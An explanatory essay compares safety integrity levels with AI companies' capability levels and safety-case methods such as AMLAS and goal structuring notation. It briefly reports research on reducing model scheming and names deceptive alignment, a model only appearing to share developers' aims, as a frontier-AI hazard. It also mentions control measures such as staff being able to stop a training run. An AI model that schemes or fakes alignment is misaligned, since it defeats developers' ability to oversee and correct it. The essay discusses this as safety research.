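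A more unusual proposal uses one neural network to estimate which SIL another AI component could achieve. The *self-enforcing network* (SEN) compares the component with four ideal profiles, for SIL 1, SIL 2, SIL 3 and "not suitable". Each profile states how fully a component should meet 44 requirements, such as coding standards, explainability and hazard analysis. Experts chose these values, and the network "learns" them by a simple rule:

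w = c × v × f

Here v is the experts' value for one requirement in one profile, f is the importance they gave it, and c is a constant. The weights w are therefore a rescaled copy of the experts' opinions. A developer enters the component's own values, and the network reports which profile is closest. Its creators tried it on four descriptions of components:

| Component | Closest profile |
|---|---|
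| Small, deterministic network with explanations | SIL 2 |
| Deep network without explanations | Not suitable |
| Deep network with the beginnings of explanations | SIL 1 by one measure, not suitable by another |
| Rule-based program | SIL 3 |

The small network matched SIL 2 even though it did not meet the requirement for a hazard and risk analysis at all. IEC 61508 does not allow good coding to make up for a missing hazard analysis, but this method does, because one of its two measures is the Euclidean distance between profiles, which adds up squared differences. Before weighting, missing one requirement completely adds 1 to that sum, the same as falling short by 0.2 on each of 25 requirements. The method is useful as a checklist of what developers still have to do. Its creators acknowledge that more experts should set the values, but even if the experts agreed perfectly, the result would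 not be a measured failure rate.

### What the AI companies' levels grade

Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels, and OpenAI rates models High or Critical in areas such as cybersecurity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls such levels a potential analogue of SILs for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models.

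Safety integrity levels and AI-specific levels grade different things. An AI company tests whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. If so, the company adds safeguards, such as limiting access, filtering answers or protecting the model against theft. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 requires sufficient safeguards before the release of a model with High capability, and also during development if the capability is Critical.

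Regulators may classify a chemical plant by how much chlorine it stores, while engineers give a SIL to the function that shuts off a leak. The AI companies' levels resemble the regulators' classification. They set no failure rate for the safeguards, so one model's filter could miss one dangerous request in 100 while another model at the same level misses one in 100,000.

Feakins and colleagues also point out that the AI companies set their levels under voluntary commitments, while SILs usually come from industry standards. A company can therefore change its own scheme, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it rewrote the policy behind its levels. Feakins and colleagues would like common standards for the individual hazards, comparable to the ASILs in ISO 26262.

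Some company results already look like claims of risk reduction. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method cut a model's *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. A tenfold reduction in risk would be at the bottom of SIL 1. But these percentages come from tests and do not measure the failure rate in ordinary use, and the same is true of OpenAI's test scores for ChatGPT.

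### The older case against SILs

Engineers criticised the use of SILs for ordinary software long before the current interest in AI. *Software SILs*, an article in the SCSC Newsletter, argues that there is no technical basis for linking the recommended techniques to the failure rate listed with them. The techniques might achieve that rate on average, but developers often claim it because they followed the techniques. Johnson, in *Safety Integrity Levels*, calls the reasoning circular. Engineers follow a recommended process because they can't measure a program's failure rate, but without that measurement they can't show that the process worked.

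In *Issues in Safety Assurance*, Thomas (2003) told a conference that SILs harm safety and that engineers should abandon them. The newsletter article more specifically criticizes SILs for giving designers no credit for diversity. If two differently designed programs can each shut down a plant, both must still meet the full SIL requirements.

*Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) describes it as widely accepted that statistical tests and operating experience can demonstrate only so much about software. Field records could still test the link between development methods and failure rates at the less demanding levels. Suppose 100 functions were built with SIL 2 methods and 100 with SIL 3 methods, and each faced one demand a year. If each function only just met its target, the SIL 2 group would have about one failure a year and the SIL 3 group about one every ten years. A few years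 of good records might reveal that difference, provided they separated software failures from hardware failures. If the programs were much better than their targets, it would take far longer.

Levels do have practical advantages. A buyer can write "SIL 2" in an order, and the valve maker, the plant owner and the assessor all know roughly what to expect. Levels also keep effort in proportion to risk, so nobody spends a year proving the correctness of a function that only prevents minor injuries. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) calls the established methods for safety-critical software effective but argues that they have major limitations for AI. Calling them effective is compatible with the criticism, because careful methods can make software safer even if nobody knows by what factor.

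The defence is weaker for learned components. A committee can draw on decades of experience when it recommends code review at SIL 2, but it would have much less experience to guide it when deciding whether neuron coverage belongs at SIL 1 or SIL 3. The levels assigned to the new techniques would therefore be even harder to justify.

### Arguing from evidence

With a safety case, developers have to justify their claims instead of completing a prescribed list. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Engineers often draw them in *goal structuring notation*, a diagram that divides a main claim into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence. It also records the assumptions and the context in which the claims hold.

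For the camera unit at SIL 2, the main claim might be that it misses fewer than one entry in 830,000 at a particular factory. The evidence would be 2.5 million staged entries without a miss. To connect the two, the developers would need to support several more claims:

- The staged entries resemble the entries at the factory.
- Enough different people took part.
- The testers would have noticed a miss.
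- Nobody has retrained the network since the test.

If only ten employees had staged the entries, a reviewer could immediately reject the second claim, however many times those employees walked in. A reviewer given only a "SIL 2" certificate would not see the problem. The example also shows that a safety case can use a SIL's target without the standard's list of techniques.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case. Braband and Schäbe, who examined the 2019 draft, note that it covers what developers should argue but not how. The preface warns that "Conformance with this standard is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle." The draft emphasises a repeatable assessment of how thorough the safety case is. Two assessors could therefore agree that a developer had considered pedestrians at night, yet disagree about whether the car detects enough of them.

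AMLAS, a method from the University of York, gives more help with the argument itself. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages and provides a reusable argument pattern for each. The example is a network that finds and identifies road signs for a self-driving car. The car may enter a junction at speed if the network misses a stop sign, or stop on a motorway if the network correctly reads a sign meant for an exit but gets its location wrong.

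The table uses the same kind of network, with some invented details:

| AMLAS stage | What the developers establish | Road-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Which hazards the network can contribute to, and where the car will drive | A missed stop sign at a junction |
| 2. Requirements | What the network must do to meet the car's safety requirements | Detect stop signs from at least 33 metres at 50 km/h |
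| 3. Data | Whether the data reflect those requirements | Pictures include worn, tilted and partly hidden signs |
| 4. Learning | Whether the choice of model and training method is suitable | The network is fast enough for the car's computer |
| 5. Verification | Whether the network meets its requirements on unseen inputs | Separate results for each type of sign and for rain |
| 6. Deployment | Whether it still meets them inside the real car | The car's camera gives pictures like those in the tests |

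The 33 metres is the distance a car needs to stop from 50 km/h. The car travels about 14 metres during a one-second delay and another 19 metres while braking at 5 m/s². Developers can therefore derive part of the network's specification from the car's requirements, even though they can't write down what every stop sign looks like.

The stages also feed back into each other. If verification shows that the network misses signs in heavy rain, the developers may have to tighten the requirements and collect more pictures. Paterson and colleagues report that AMLAS has been used in healthcare, the car industry and aerospace, and has informed defence guidance. This shows that developers in different fields can follow the method, but not that their products have fewer accidents. They also say they are mainly concerned with conventional machine learning, such as image classifiers, and not with generative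 AI.

### How much credit should the network get?

A network can pass through all six stages of AMLAS without anyone understanding how it recognises a stop sign. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this a serious gap in critical systems. They define assurance as a justified claim that harmful failures will stay below some limit. For the most critical systems, where the limit is typically one failure in a billion demands, they require both tests and a near-complete understanding of how the system works.

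They say engineers can avoid faults, tolerate them with backups and monitors, or limit the damage and recover afterwards. They rely mainly on tolerance because they think nobody can yet understand a network well enough to rule out faults in it. They compare this with how engineers have long handled commercial software of uncertain origin, surrounding it with something better understood so that they did not need to trust it fully.

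Bloomfield and Rushby call their approach the *dependability* perspective and contrast it with the *trustworthiness* perspective, which seeks assurance for the network itself. They see a spectrum between the two, based on how much a safety case relies on the network. AMLAS seems closer to the trustworthiness perspective.

Even partial credit can be useful. Suppose a car also has a map of stop signs, and the map omits one sign in 100 because it is new or temporary. If the safety case gives the network no credit, the assumed rate of missed signs is one in 100. If it credits the network with detecting nine in ten of the omitted signs, the assumed rate falls to one in 1,000. By the zero-failure rule, the developers could support that credit with 29 detections in a row, provided the 29 signs are a fair sample of those that the map omits. Once somebody had found the signs, the test would take an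 afternoon of driving, whereas a failure rate of one in a billion would be impractical to demonstrate.

Recovery is the right strategy when a failure does limited damage and engineers can learn from it. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against relying on it where the consequences would be irreversible, though its techniques could still give early warning of trouble.

### Confirmation bias and missing numbers

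People who write a safety case usually want to show that their system is safe, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, which gave the people involved in it false confidence. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that many of them had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

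Feakins and colleagues call this kind of exercise "paper safety". They report that the AI safety researcher Greenblatt has similar doubts about safety cases for AI, because he thinks they make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that developers should start the safety case when they start the design and use it to decide what evidence to collect. This would help, but people can also be biased at the start of a project.

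It might help more to have an independent reviewer argue that the system is dangerous. Some AI researchers recommend reviewing such an argument, called a *risk case*, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. These are weak objections to using risk cases and safety cases together. A reviewer who had to argue that the camera unit was dangerous would have a good reason to ask who had staged the 2.5 million entries.

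A safety case may also lack an overall measure of confidence. Suppose the main claim depends on ten smaller claims, and the reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, their confidence that all ten are true is only about 60%. It would be 50% if no two claims could be false together, and 95% if all ten would be false together. Few reviewers could say which of these figures is closest to the truth.

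A SIL gives a definite number, but for software that number is partly a convention. A safety case at least lets reviewers see which claims are weakest. They can then ask for more evidence for them or, if none is available, lower the claimed reliability.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Applying safety cases to general-purpose models is harder because there is no agreed list of hazards. Feakins and colleagues cite a definition of catastrophe that requires billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much harm. In conventional safety engineering, the possibility of injuring one person is enough to make something a hazard.

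At the other extreme, Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of human extinction appears infinite, so even a negligible probability of it produces an infinite risk. They suggest easing the problem with the British principle of reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop when further measures would cost grossly more than their benefit. But if the harm is infinite, no cost would be disproportionate, so the company could never stop. Somebody would still have to decide what probability of extinction is tolerable.

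Their main criticism is that AI developers tend to write the safety case after the model is built and base it mainly on not having found dangerous behaviour. They contrast this with aviation, where engineers rely on the design decisions that made a crash unlikely, as well as on test flights without a crash and other tests such as bird strikes. For a language model, the equivalent decisions would include what to remove from the training data and how to train the model.

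Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case of their own, whose main claim is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". They divide this claim into two hazardous events, the use of the model for weapons of mass destruction and *deceptive alignment*, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each event, they call for evidence from development, deployment and the period after release. The sketch shows where evidence should go, but covering two events cannot support a claim about every catastrophe. The evidence also comes from published research on various models instead of tests of one system.

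In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. This would partly answer the criticism, because developers would have to make their argument before they had a finished model to test. They could use results from smaller models and earlier stages of the run, and evidence that the model cannot reach outside computers during training and that staff can stop it. The hardest claim to support would be that the larger model will behave like the smaller ones. Reviewers would also need to agree in advance which results would stop the run. Otherwise developers could find a reason to continue whatever the tests showed.
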